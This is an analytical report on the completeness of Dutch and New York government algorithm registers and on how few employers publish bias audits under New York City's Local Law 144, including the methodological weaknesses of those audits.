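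The municipal figures are more reliable. Only 114 of the 342 municipalities had published anything, and the other 228 very likely had something to list, since they also pay social assistance. If each municipality had five impactful algorithms, the lowest of the developers' figures, there would be 1,710 in total. The register held roughly 220 municipal entries in the two more serious categories, or 13 percent of that total. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because a single entry can describe a system that many municipalities share, as the entries from the Inlichtingenbureau do.

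For its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems, only 5 percent of which were in the Dutch algorithm register.

The 5 percent figure, which campaigners and members of parliament have since quoted, makes the register look worse than it was. The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), lists only 120 of the 433 systems as in use, 167 as ongoing experiments, 141 as ended, and five as status unknown. The register contained 22 of the 433. If all 22 were in use, it covered 18 percent of the working systems. When a member of parliament asked about the 5 percent, the government reasonably replied that not every AI system has to be in the register (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

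That answer does not cover the most serious systems. The agencies told the auditors that 30 systems in use or in development were probably high-risk under the AI Act. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 30, eight high-risk systems would have been unregistered. The real number was almost certainly higher, because agencies also register many harmless systems.

The auditors did not check whether the organisations' survey answers were correct or complete. They left out military and national security systems and counted only software that learns from data. This excluded, for example, a decision tree that applies the rules for an allowance, which may matter more to a household than a chatbot does. The 5 percent is therefore the registered share of the government's AI systems, not of all its algorithms.

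Some agencies may have left systems unregistered because they did not know they had them. Agencies had bought 83 of the 287 current systems and experiments from outside suppliers, and one organisation told the auditors there was a real chance of unknowingly acquiring AI inside ordinary software. Several could not rule out that they were using a system the AI Act would ban.

An agency's own inventory measures a register's coverage better than a national guess or a survey of AI alone, and the Tax Administration has one. In June 2025 the finance ministry reported that the Tax Administration had 84 impactful algorithms and no high-risk AI. The register covered 39 of the 84 algorithms, a little under half, in 35 entries, because some entries combine related algorithms. This was more than four years after the government resigned over the child benefit scandal, for which the Tax Administration was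 responsible. The separate benefits agency did not expect to finish its entries until 2026.

Outsiders who try to count the systems themselves run into the same disorder. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sent freedom of information requests about algorithms to the ten largest municipalities. According to its *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (December 2025), only Nijmegen answered within the legal deadline of four weeks. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen supplied documents late.

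Bits of Freedom thought municipalities answered late because their inventories were in poor shape and they had little experience of accounting for algorithms in public, though the offices handling requests may just have been overworked. Even Amsterdam, which had run a register for five years, missed the deadline. The documents also showed that municipalities often used their most complex and invasive algorithms on benefit recipients, teenagers and residents of "problem neighbourhoods", so omissions would hurt these groups most. Bits of Freedom wants Parliament to make registration compulsory for high-impact algorithms.

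### Why Dutch registration is still voluntary

An earlier Dutch government had planned to make registration a legal duty, at least for high-risk algorithms. In December 2023 the ministries promised that the national register would be fully up to date in 2025. A year later, Open State found that the fifteen ministries together accounted for 4 percent of the entries and that five had published none.

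In June 2025, interior ministry officials advised the state secretary against a legal duty to register algorithms. In their memo, *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), they argued that it would slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. One of the memo's attachments calls the alternative "obligatory self-regulation".

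The state secretary, E. van Marum, agreed. Van Marum's letter to parliament of 9 September 2025, the interior ministry's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, said that a legal duty was not yet appropriate. The register had reached 1,000 entries, departments had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of the year, and government auditors would check the entries. The ministry was also turning its algorithm guidance into standards that an independent auditor could check, so that public bodies could account for the results to councils and other elected representatives.

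The argument about delay has some merit, because agencies might stop registering systems while they waited for lawyers to settle what the law covered. It would have been more convincing in 2022, before three years had passed under the voluntary approach.

The cost of supervision is a weaker reason for not legislating because, according to Van Marum's own letter, complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. If so, the government needs to pay for supervision with or without a law. By declining to legislate, it saved only the cost of letting a supervisor order an agency to register a system.

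Without that power, the deadlines have slipped. An August 2025 letter from the Dutch government limited the end-of-year deadline to high-risk AI and left each department to plan when it would add its impactful algorithms. The education ministry expected to have its impactful algorithms in the register by 1 July 2026. The defence ministry was still making its inventory and would then examine whether it could publish any high-risk or impactful systems it found. The interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, dated 12 June 2026, still listed filling the register as work in progress.

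Agencies have little to gain by registering their systems quickly, since an official who leaves one out breaks no law and faces no fine. Open State found that public bodies see transparency about algorithms as a risk and look to one another for leadership. Agencies with the most to explain also have the most reason to delay. Given these incentives, 1,275 entries is a respectable total.

### New York's inventories

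New York City and New York State both require their agencies to report their systems, but so far this has not produced full lists.

New York City's Local Law 35, which is separate from the hiring-audit law, requires a yearly report on the algorithmic tools that city agencies use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office told City & State that the March 2026 report documented a record number of tools (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). The state's auditors think some tools are missing from the list, and the record total doesn't show how many.

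State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli audited the city's management of AI in 2023, using a sample of agencies that included the police, the education department and child protection services. In a follow-up published in August 2026, he reported that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations as of April. It still had no complete inventory of AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. Risk assessments were partly voluntary, and residents had no formal way to raise a concern about an AI system.

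The City Council has tried to fix some of this by creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The law required the city to open the office by June 2026. City Hall told City & State that the budget provided for six positions, but had announced nothing more about the office's work. Such an office could check the list against the tools agencies actually use, which nobody now does systematically.

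New York State published its first inventory on 30 December 2025. It listed 19 programs from only 13 of about 100 agencies, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), an article on the news site New York Focus. The programs ranged from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. Dru Rai, who directs the state's technology office, told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" and suggested that agencies might have withheld programs for safety or privacy reasons. The office had not validated the entries.

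Zou compared the inventory with state contract records and systems that agencies had publicised. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed tools for checking documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. At least seven county social services departments used chatbots that were not listed. One of them, Onondaga County, said it had not taken part in the first round and would join the next.

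Dataminr, a service that uses AI to monitor threats, is the clearest case. The state's homeland security department and the State Police both use it, according to contract records, but only the department listed it. The State Police did not appear in the inventory at all. A spokesperson said that the force used Dataminr only for notifications, not for criminal investigations, and would not say which other programs it used. Neither the police nor the technology office would say whether the force had submitted anything for review.

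This is better evidence than Open State's 2 percent, because Zou identified particular missing systems. But it cannot give a total, because Zou could find a missing program only if it appeared in another source, such as a contract or a press release. A tool that an agency built quietly for itself may not appear in any.

The Netherlands has a slightly smaller population than New York but about 67 times as many entries, under a voluntary scheme. Much of the difference comes from scope, because the Dutch list includes municipalities and simple software, while New York's covers only state-level AI that directly affects the public. Still, New York's reporting order achieved little when agencies could decide what it covered and nobody checked their answers. This weakens the case for compulsory registration as the main remedy and supports reformers who also want a clear definition and an outside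 check.

### Definitions and exemptions

New York's order applied to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions and directly affect the public. The state excluded "back-office or purely internal" tools. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could easily disagree about which tools fall under that exclusion. Software used internally to decide which grant applications staff read first, or which families a child welfare team visits, may change the lives of those applicants and families.

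The Division of Criminal Justice Services is not in the inventory because the state's technology office decided that the division used nothing that met the definition of AI. Yet the division maintains intelligence centres that receive data from police technology, and it gives counties money to buy equipment such as drones and gunshot detectors. It does not track how grant recipients use AI, so the inventory does not show policing tools that the state pays for.

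Dutch agencies have similar trouble with "risk selection", which means using software to pick files for closer inspection. Parliament specifically asked for these tools to be in the register. According to the interior ministry's June 2026 letter, researchers who questioned public agencies in 2025 thought that some might not recognise their own tools as risk selection. Ordinary selection is hard to distinguish in practice from selection based on a profile of the person. The agencies also said that they did not mention in their decisions that risk selection had played a part, though some were working on it. The register may be the only place where the person who gets the decision can learn about the software, but it will not help if the agency has not recognised its tool as risk selection.

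The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that agencies have an incentive to understate risk, which adds to the problem of honest confusion. The AI Act imposes no further duties on a system that an agency classes as minimal risk, but sets strict requirements on data, accuracy and risk management for one classed as high-risk. Agencies classed 155 of the 287 current systems in the court's survey as minimal risk and 30 as high-risk. Three organisations put software for comparing fingerprints into three different categories. They may have used it for different purposes, which the Act treats differently, so the disagreement does not prove that any of them deliberately chose too low a category, but it does show that an outsider cannot rely on the label. Zou notes that California reported that none of its agencies had used high-risk AI in the previous year, despite public controversies over several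 programs.

A better definition of which systems to list seems to help. Langevin contrasted New York's rules with those for the US federal inventory. The federal rules require agencies to ask whether a system could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and several stages of review follow. New York updated its policy in June 2026, but it narrowed the duty to report from "state entities" to "state agencies" without explaining whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority still had to report. It also dropped a requirement that certain agencies assess risks with the technology office. The next inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

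Exemptions for policing and security are deliberate. A police force may have good reason to hide how it detects a particular fraud, but it can usually disclose that it owns a facial recognition system without helping anyone evade it. New York's rules let agencies ask to withhold a program entirely, and the state has not published how many programs have been withheld. Publishing that count alone would let readers see how much of the list is missing. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the law on state agencies' use of AI, blames Governor Kathy Hochul for weakening it. The version Hochul signed in 2024 allows the state to redact details from the public inventory.

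The EU's compulsory database of high-risk AI systems should eventually remove some of this discretion. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer, the timetable in the 2024 Act would apply the rules to high-risk systems that agencies started using after August 2026. Government systems already in use had until August 2030, so for four years the database could have omitted the older systems that prompted demands for registers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027.

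It will also depend on the same classifications, since an agency that decides its system is not high-risk has no reason to register it as high-risk. Entries for policing will go into the section closed to the public. The Dutch police told the Court of Audit that they were using 23 AI systems, more than any other organisation in the survey.

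## How many employers published a bias audit

Few employers have published a bias audit under Local Law 144. A search in late 2023 found audits from 18 of 391 employers. A year later, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits from 31 organisations, including some software vendors that the law does not cover. That appears to be the latest full count. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits* lists the American Civil Liberties Union's public tracker as active but gives no total.

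Nobody knows how many employers in New York owe an audit, so these numbers don't give a compliance rate, though they look very low against the city's many thousands of employers. The Dutch Court of Audit could ask government organisations which AI systems they ran, but New York has no comparable list for private employers.

### How the students searched

The figure of 18 comes from *Null Compliance*, for which researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports drew up a list of employers and checked each one. Gerchick and colleagues instead looked wherever an audit might turn up, which is a good way to find audits but can't show how many employers have none.

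The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022. They added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search that summer. After removing companies far from New York, they had 511 employers and picked 391 at random.

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students in a Cornell lecture course searched for audits and transparency notices for extra credit. After an hour's training, they looked as a job seeker might, on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, for no more than 30 minutes per employer. Each student had four employers to check, so some employers were searched more than once. The students saved anything that might be an audit or notice, and the researchers removed what wasn't. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices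 that employers send only to applicants.

The researchers then emailed the employers in two rounds to ask what they had missed. Twenty-six employers completed a survey and 15 replied in some other way. This turned up two more audits.

| Employers | Number | With an audit | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
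| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Seven had an audit but no notice that anyone could find, and two had a notice but no audit. Some of the seven may have done nothing wrong, because notices usually accompany a job advertisement and an employer can also send them directly to applicants.

About 5 percent of the employers hiring in New York had an audit. That figure may be too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers added to their list 14 employers whose audits they had found in the pilot search. They sampled about three quarters of the list, so roughly 11 of the 14 were probably in the study. Some would have been included anyway because they hire from Cornell, but others were included only because they had published an audit.

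The students may also have missed some audits. Two of the 41 employers that replied had an audit that the search had not found. If the same share of the other 350 did, the search missed about 17 more, which would nearly double the count. The number missed is probably lower, because an employer with an audit to show had more reason to reply. Either way, most employers in the sample had apparently not published an audit. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so the results may not hold for shops, restaurants or warehouses.

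### What an applicant would find

The students often failed to find a notice or an audit within half an hour, although they clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Half an hour is a long time to spend on the small print of one job application, and an applicant who did this for 50 employers would need 25 hours.

Employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable PDFs. On large companies' websites, they were mixed in with privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and pay gap studies. Even trained students had trouble telling these apart, and only 31 percent of the documents they flagged as possible bias audits were bias audits.

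Some documents contradicted themselves. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Several supposed transparency notices said that the company did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone. The law can still apply to an employer that does not rely on a tool alone.

Most of the searches probably failed because there was no published audit to find, so they don't measure how hard employers make it to locate the audits they do publish. The two audits found only through emails are better evidence of that difficulty. A job seeker can't survey every employer and wait three weeks for an answer.

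The 18 audits included only 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor. None explained its results well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The law doesn't even require a report to explain that a lower impact ratio means a more unequal result. One audit, of a tool used by the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. Only three of the notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool used.

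In late 2023, hardly anyone could give the informed consent that Stoyanovich expected the law to support. Clearer documents in a standard place would be easier to find and read, but this would not help with employers that publish nothing.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Whether Local Law 144 requires an audit depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two banks license the same program to score CVs. The first gives the score more weight than anything else, so it must publish a bias audit. The second gives the score the same weight as an interview and never uses it to overrule a recruiter, so it doesn't have to. If neither bank publishes an audit, only the first is breaking the law, but an applicant checking their websites can't tell which one it is.

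*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. "Null compliance" means that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied. They cannot tell for these banks because the answer depends on weights that only each bank can see.

Even the bank may not know how much its hiring managers rely on an AI score. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a plain-language account of the study, gives the example of a company that officially gives an AI score the same weight as other factors while its hiring manager pays most attention to the score. It says it is "not clear how that would come to light".

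The right to complain to DCWP doesn't help much, because someone who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, some of them innocent. The employer may not use an AEDT, or it may send its notices by email or post. The law allows that, but it would not excuse a missing audit summary.

An employer may also have no published audit because it is violating the law, knowingly or not. It may never have heard of the law. It may be using its tool while it looks for an auditor, although the audit has to come first. Or it may have paid for an audit and decided that publishing the results was too risky. An employer that posted its audit on a hard-to-find page of its website may also be in violation, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place.

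The seventh reason, that the employer has decided the law doesn't cover its tool, is legitimate only if the employer is right. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The published results don't show how many of those 23 had no tool and how many had a tool they considered exempt.

Some employers considered themselves exempt, and *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, September 2023) reported the reasons they were discussing with their lawyers. Several clients of Paul White, who audits workforce practices at Resolution Economics, put their audits aside after DCWP issued its final rules in April 2023. They argued that the law didn't cover them because people were involved enough in their decisions.

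That may be true for a job with ten applicants. It is harder to believe for a job with 500, when the software ranks everyone and recruiters read the top 30. The score is one factor among several for those 30, but it is the only factor for the other 470, whose applications nobody reads. K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Fleischer-Black that the law arguably covers a tool that leaves only 30 CVs for human review. But the rules don't specify how many applicants software may discard, so an employer can take the opposite view in good faith.

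Some companies may have argued that they had to show the results only to current candidates, not to the public. This argument conflicts with DCWP's rules on where the summary must appear.

A company can also lawfully have no audit to publish if it doesn't use AEDTs for New York jobs. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using them for those jobs to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. This is the study's clearest example of the law changing an employer's behavior. Whether applicants were better off depends on how fairly the company's recruiters treat people without the software, which nobody has to measure.

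Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, told Fleischer-Black that some companies had discussed the same step, but Kumarasamy didn't know whether any had taken it. James Sherer of BakerHostetler warned that removing New York's applicants from the pool could worsen a tool's results elsewhere, because they are unusually diverse.

### Why nobody can calculate a violation rate

The violation rate is the number of employers that owe an audit and haven't published one, divided by the number that owe one. The study could not establish either number. Take the 267 employers with open jobs in New York and assume that all 14 with audits were obliged to publish them:

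- If only those 14 owed an audit, nobody broke the law and the violation rate is zero.
- If 40 owed one, 26 broke the law and the rate is 65 percent.
- If all 267 owed one, 253 broke the law and the rate is 95 percent.

The students would have found the same thing in all three cases. Even the assumption about the 14 is uncertain, because some employers may publish an audit the law doesn't require, out of caution or to improve their reputation. The employer with the long disclaimer said its audit wasn't required.

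Estimates of how many companies use hiring software don't show how many had to publish an audit. Fleischer-Black cites studies suggesting that about 75 percent of large companies use automated employment decision tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and they cite an industry report that more than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applications. But some of that software may do little more than store CVs, and some of the companies may not be hiring in New York. The figures also don't show how much weight employers give to the software's scores.

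A proper estimate would need three facts about each employer in a random sample: which programs score or rank applicants for its New York jobs, how much the scores count in practice, and whether an audit exists. Software logs would be better evidence of how much the scores count than written hiring policies, which would not be enough on their own. The logs could show how often recruiters opened low-ranked applications or chose someone the software had marked down. Vendors' customer lists and auditors' client lists would help check the employers' answers. A few hundred employers would be enough if they could not refuse to take part.

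That last condition rules out academic researchers and perhaps DCWP. *Null Compliance* reports that Local Law 144 gave the agency no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, notes in a discussion of consumer protection law that DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, but this doesn't settle whether the power extends to hiring tools. WilmerHale also advises companies to make an inventory of their AEDTs, so some may not have a list to hand over.

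Two newer measures could supply part of the missing information. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees. Both houses of the state legislature also passed a bill in June that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on AI's impact on hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). But no one could calculate a violation rate from either measure unless employers had to explain how they use the scores.

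The city could also require any employer that scores applicants with software but considers itself exempt to publish a short explanation of why. Applicants could then distinguish employers that claim an exemption from those that have no such software, and DCWP could check the stated reasons.

### Why a lawyer may advise silence

A published audit can help someone sue the employer. It shows how each group fared at one stage of hiring, which can supply much of the statistical evidence needed for a disparate impact case. Without it, an unsuccessful applicant would usually have to sue to get the figures.

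An employer can instead publish nothing and risk a city fine. Null compliance makes that fine less likely, because outsiders can't tell whether the law requires an audit. The researchers suggest that lawyers may therefore advise employers to break the city's law rather than publish evidence that someone could use against them. Sherer raised the same worry to Fleischer-Black, that litigators, competitors or anyone else could collect the published details.

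An employer can still face a discrimination claim after a good audit result, such as a ratio above 0.8. The most cautious employer might avoid an audit altogether, since it can't be made to hand over figures it never calculated. That would be the worst outcome for applicants, because not even the employer would know whether its tool was treating them unequally.

It is less clear how much employers have to fear from publishing an audit. The researchers cite the EEOC's 2023 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup as one example of a costlier threat than the city's fines, but the settlement was $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine for a year. According to the EEOC, the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A Local Law 144 audit would not have exposed that, because it doesn't cover age.

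The federal legal risk has also shrunk since the study because the EEOC is retreating from disparate impact. But the Civil Rights Act still contains the protections, as former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). A lawyer therefore can't tell a client to ignore the risk.

Employers have a motive to withhold bad audits, but it is harder to show how many do. Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports, nine were below 0.8 and 377, or nearly 98 percent, were above it. The researchers doubted that almost all the tools in use performed this well. (They also give a figure of 96 percent, which doesn't match these counts.) Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* reported that many tools, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for audits and never posted them.

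The nine low ratios are weaker evidence of withholding than they seem. The auditors were talking about tools, whereas the researchers counted ratios, and each report contained about 30 ratios on average. A tool falls short of the four-fifths rule if even one group's ratio is below 0.8. The nine low ratios could all have come from one report, or they could have come from nine of the 13, in which case most of the published reports would have shown a tool falling short, much as the auditors described. That second possibility is more plausible given the larger collection, where 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

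Some employers did publish poor figures. Two of the five companies whose audits Fleischer-Black examined reported ratios well below 0.8. The Hartford, an insurer, reported ratios as low as 0.33 for groups of fewer than ten applicants, and warned that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless". Frito-Lay's lowest ratio was 0.62. Employers may find it easier to publish a low ratio when the sample is small, because they can blame chance.

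The auditors' accounts and one deleted report are therefore the best evidence that employers withheld bad results. An employer had taken down its audit before the study began, but the ACLU had saved a copy, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two demographic categories. The employer didn't respond to the researchers. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but the rules require a summary to stay up for six months after the last use. If the law covered the tool and the employer used it after enforcement began on 5 July 2023, the summary should have stayed online until at least January 2024.

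## What the published bias audits measured and missed

Readers of a published audit usually can't tell whether the tool treats applicants equally. Many audits use data on other employers' applicants, leave out people whose sex or race is unknown, or test the tool at a cutoff the employer may never use. Local Law 144 allows most of these practices.

The fullest evidence comes from Gerchick and colleagues, who collected every audit they could find. Their dataset covers July 2023 to early November 2024 and contains 44 reports, which 11 auditors produced and 31 organisations posted. One report can cover several tools or jobs, so they counted each pairing of a tool and a job as a separate audit, for a total of 116. None of these audits dealt only with promotions.

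Six researchers copied out the audits' tables and checked every entry against the original. In some tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who had applied. Rounding may explain some of these errors. The researchers kept the figures as published because they could not tell which number was wrong.

In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date the employer first used the tool, though they say the law requires it. In 62 percent, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for, but the law lets employers leave that out. Four audits did not name the auditor.

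An employer may use a tool only if someone has audited it within the past year, so most reports from 2023 should have been followed by a new one in 2024. The researchers found a new report for 13 of the 25 organisations. Some of the other 12 may have stopped using their tools, and some may have posted a new report that the researchers missed.

Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, so readers could no longer see the earlier figures unless they had saved them. A reader who had both reports and saw a ratio fall from 0.95 to 0.85 usually could not tell whether the vendor had changed the software or different people had applied, because the reports seldom identified the software version.

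### Whose applicants the audits counted

About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16 percent used test data, and the rest did not specify which.

Audits that used real records often drew some of them from other employers, because the law lets employers pool their records. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide one employer's results. Suppose an employer contributes 1,000 applicants, half of them women, to a pool of 100,000. It advances 20 percent of its men and 10 percent of its women, a ratio of 0.5. If the other employers in the pool advance 20 percent of both, the pooled ratio is 0.995. The first employer can post that figure on its own website and comply with the law.

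This can easily happen when employers set their own cutoffs, since one may reject only the weakest tenth of applicants while another rejects all but the best tenth. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it.

They also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. The airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington had posted audits of tools from HireVue, a hiring-software company, and parts of these audits seemed to come from the same calculations. DCI Consulting carried out every audit with duplicates. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which is lawful. But someone who reads two of these reports may mistake a single test for two separate tests that reached the same result.

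One auditor made up applicants' scores for the test data with a standard Python function that picks a random number from a range. Random numbers are unrelated to race or sex, so in a large sample every impact ratio will be close to 1, however the hiring tool treats real people. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. DCWP requires only an explanation of where test data came from, so a made-up dataset can meet the rules if the auditor discloses that it was made up.

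Auditors who use real records also have a lot of freedom in choosing them. The law does not fix the period that the data must cover, and IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* suggests that one, two, three or more years could be reasonable, depending on how many people apply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino saw published audits whose mix of applicants made them doubt that the data came from New York. They want the law to require New York data from the past 12 months. That would make audits easier to compare, but an employer with 200 applicants a year would have very small demographic groups.

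An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would never do this, but a reader of the finished report has no way to check whether it was done.

### What the impact ratios can show

At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each type of comparison as a separate set of results, 23 percent of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41 percent of those sets, a non-white group advanced or scored well at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

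The low ratios don't show that half the tools discriminate. If a tool ignores race and advances half of all applicants, a group of 20 people will have a ratio below 0.8 against a large group whenever seven or fewer of them advance, which happens by chance about 13 percent of the time. With six such groups in an audit, the chance of at least one low ratio is 57 percent. Many groups in the real audits were larger, so chance won't explain every low figure. But one low ratio in a long table is weak evidence against a tool, and because of the unmarked duplicates, the study may have counted some low ratios more than once.

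High ratios are no more reliable, partly because auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with. Under the law, the comparison group should be the one that does best, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits had a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools. DCI combined data in a way that sometimes produced a comparison group that was not the best performer. Another audit apparently used the best performer among groups that made up more than 2 percent of applicants.

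The choice of comparison group can move a result across the four-fifths line. If three groups advance at rates of 60, 50 and 44 percent, the third group's ratio is 0.73 when measured against the first group and 0.88 when measured against the second. In the latter case, the only hint that something is unusual is the first group's ratio of 1.2.

Auditors had some reason to dislike the official method. In traditional discrimination analysis, the analyst decides which groups to compare before looking at the data. One auditor complained in an early draft of *Auditing Work* that New York's method uses the results to choose the reference group, which undermines the statistics and invites cherry-picking. If four of five people in a tiny group advance, that 80 percent rate can become the standard for every other group. Leaving tiny groups out of the comparison solves that problem, but a rule should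 require it in every audit rather than leaving the choice to each auditor.

The tables also leave out small groups. *Null Compliance* found that the 13 reports it examined omitted a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups, under the exemption for groups below 2 percent of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exemption because it excludes some of the people most exposed to bias. Their concern is fair, but abolishing it would not help much. They cite census figures in which Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up about 0.04 percent of New York's population, or four people in a typical pool of 10,000, which is too few for a meaningful ratio. An auditor could say more about such groups by combining several years of data or looking at individual applications.

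A job seeker could read the ratios for two tools backwards. The coding-test company HackerRank published audits of its software for detecting plagiarism and analysing images, where applicants do not want to be "selected", so a group with a low selection rate is better off. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of the ratios for this reason.

An impact ratio compares how often groups advance, but doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would have nearly perfect ratios in a large audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that equal ratios do not show that a model assesses qualifications correctly or treats individuals without bias, and that the model is one step in a long hiring process. An audit can't detect a job advertisement that few Black job seekers saw, or a manager who ignores the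 women on a balanced shortlist.

### When nobody knows who applied

Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and many don't. In 83 percent of the audits, race, sex or both were missing for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those with complete records. The law requires the audit summary to report their number but excludes them from the ratios.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 45 women advance. The reported ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. Another 50 people apply, but the employer has no record of their sex, and the audit omits how many of them advance.

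Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such a ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. Call the number of women known to have applied *n*, the number known to have advanced *s*, and the number of people with no recorded sex *x*. The true selection rate for women then lies between these limits:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants were women and none advanced. The upper limit assumes that all were women and all advanced. With the numbers above:

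- lowest rate: 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30, so the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6
- highest rate: 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63, so the ratio is 0.63 ÷ 0.5 = about 1.27

Either women or men could therefore be at a serious disadvantage despite the reported ratio of 0.9. At the upper limit, women become the best-performing group and the men's ratio drops to 0.79.

The formula keeps the men's rate fixed at 50 percent, so slightly more extreme results are possible. If the unknown applicants were 12 men who advanced and 38 women who did not, the women's ratio would be 0.59.

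The researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, including those already reported as below it. This figure is a maximum rather than an estimate, because it assumes for each ratio that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question and failed, which can't be true of all groups at once. For the smallest groups, the limits are so wide that the ratio could be almost anything.

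The researchers also tried the milder assumption that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else. The share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 then fell to 28 percent. In the example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would be women, and the women's ratio would lie between 0.72 and 1.12.

The 28 percent figure is the more useful of the two, though it may be too low. People who leave the question blank may differ from those who answer it, for example in expecting discrimination. The researchers reviewed earlier work on demographic data in employment and concluded that the two groups were unlikely to have the same make-up. Together, the two figures show that many of the reassuring ratios depend on people the auditor could not classify.

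Employers know which of the unclassified applicants advanced, so they could narrow the uncertainty without asking applicants anything more. If the audit disclosed that 24 of the 50 had advanced, readers could work out that the women's ratio would be 0.92 if all 50 were women, and about 0.6 if the 24 were all men and the other 26 all women. This would not settle the question, but readers could judge how unlikely the second pattern is.

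### Why the median can hide a disparity

In their paper *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) objected to the median-based scoring rate before enforcement began. They argued that an employer might set its cutoff at any score, while the official ratio covers only the case where exactly half of all applicants pass.

Suppose that two groups of 100 people apply and that 50 from each score above the median. The scores of group B bunch together near the middle, while those of group A spread out towards both ends. The ratio for group B then depends on how many people the employer takes:

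| Who advances | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Top 60 | 36 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The audit would report the first row. If the employer interviews 20 people, the last row is the one that matters to applicants, and there members of group B are one-ninth as likely as members of group A to get an interview.

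Filippi and colleagues consider the average scores in DCWP's first draft even worse, because two groups can have the same average but very different numbers of high scorers. They propose measuring the average impact ratio across all possible cutoffs and the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In the three rows above, the average ratio is 0.59, and the ratio is at least 0.8 at only one of the three cutoffs.

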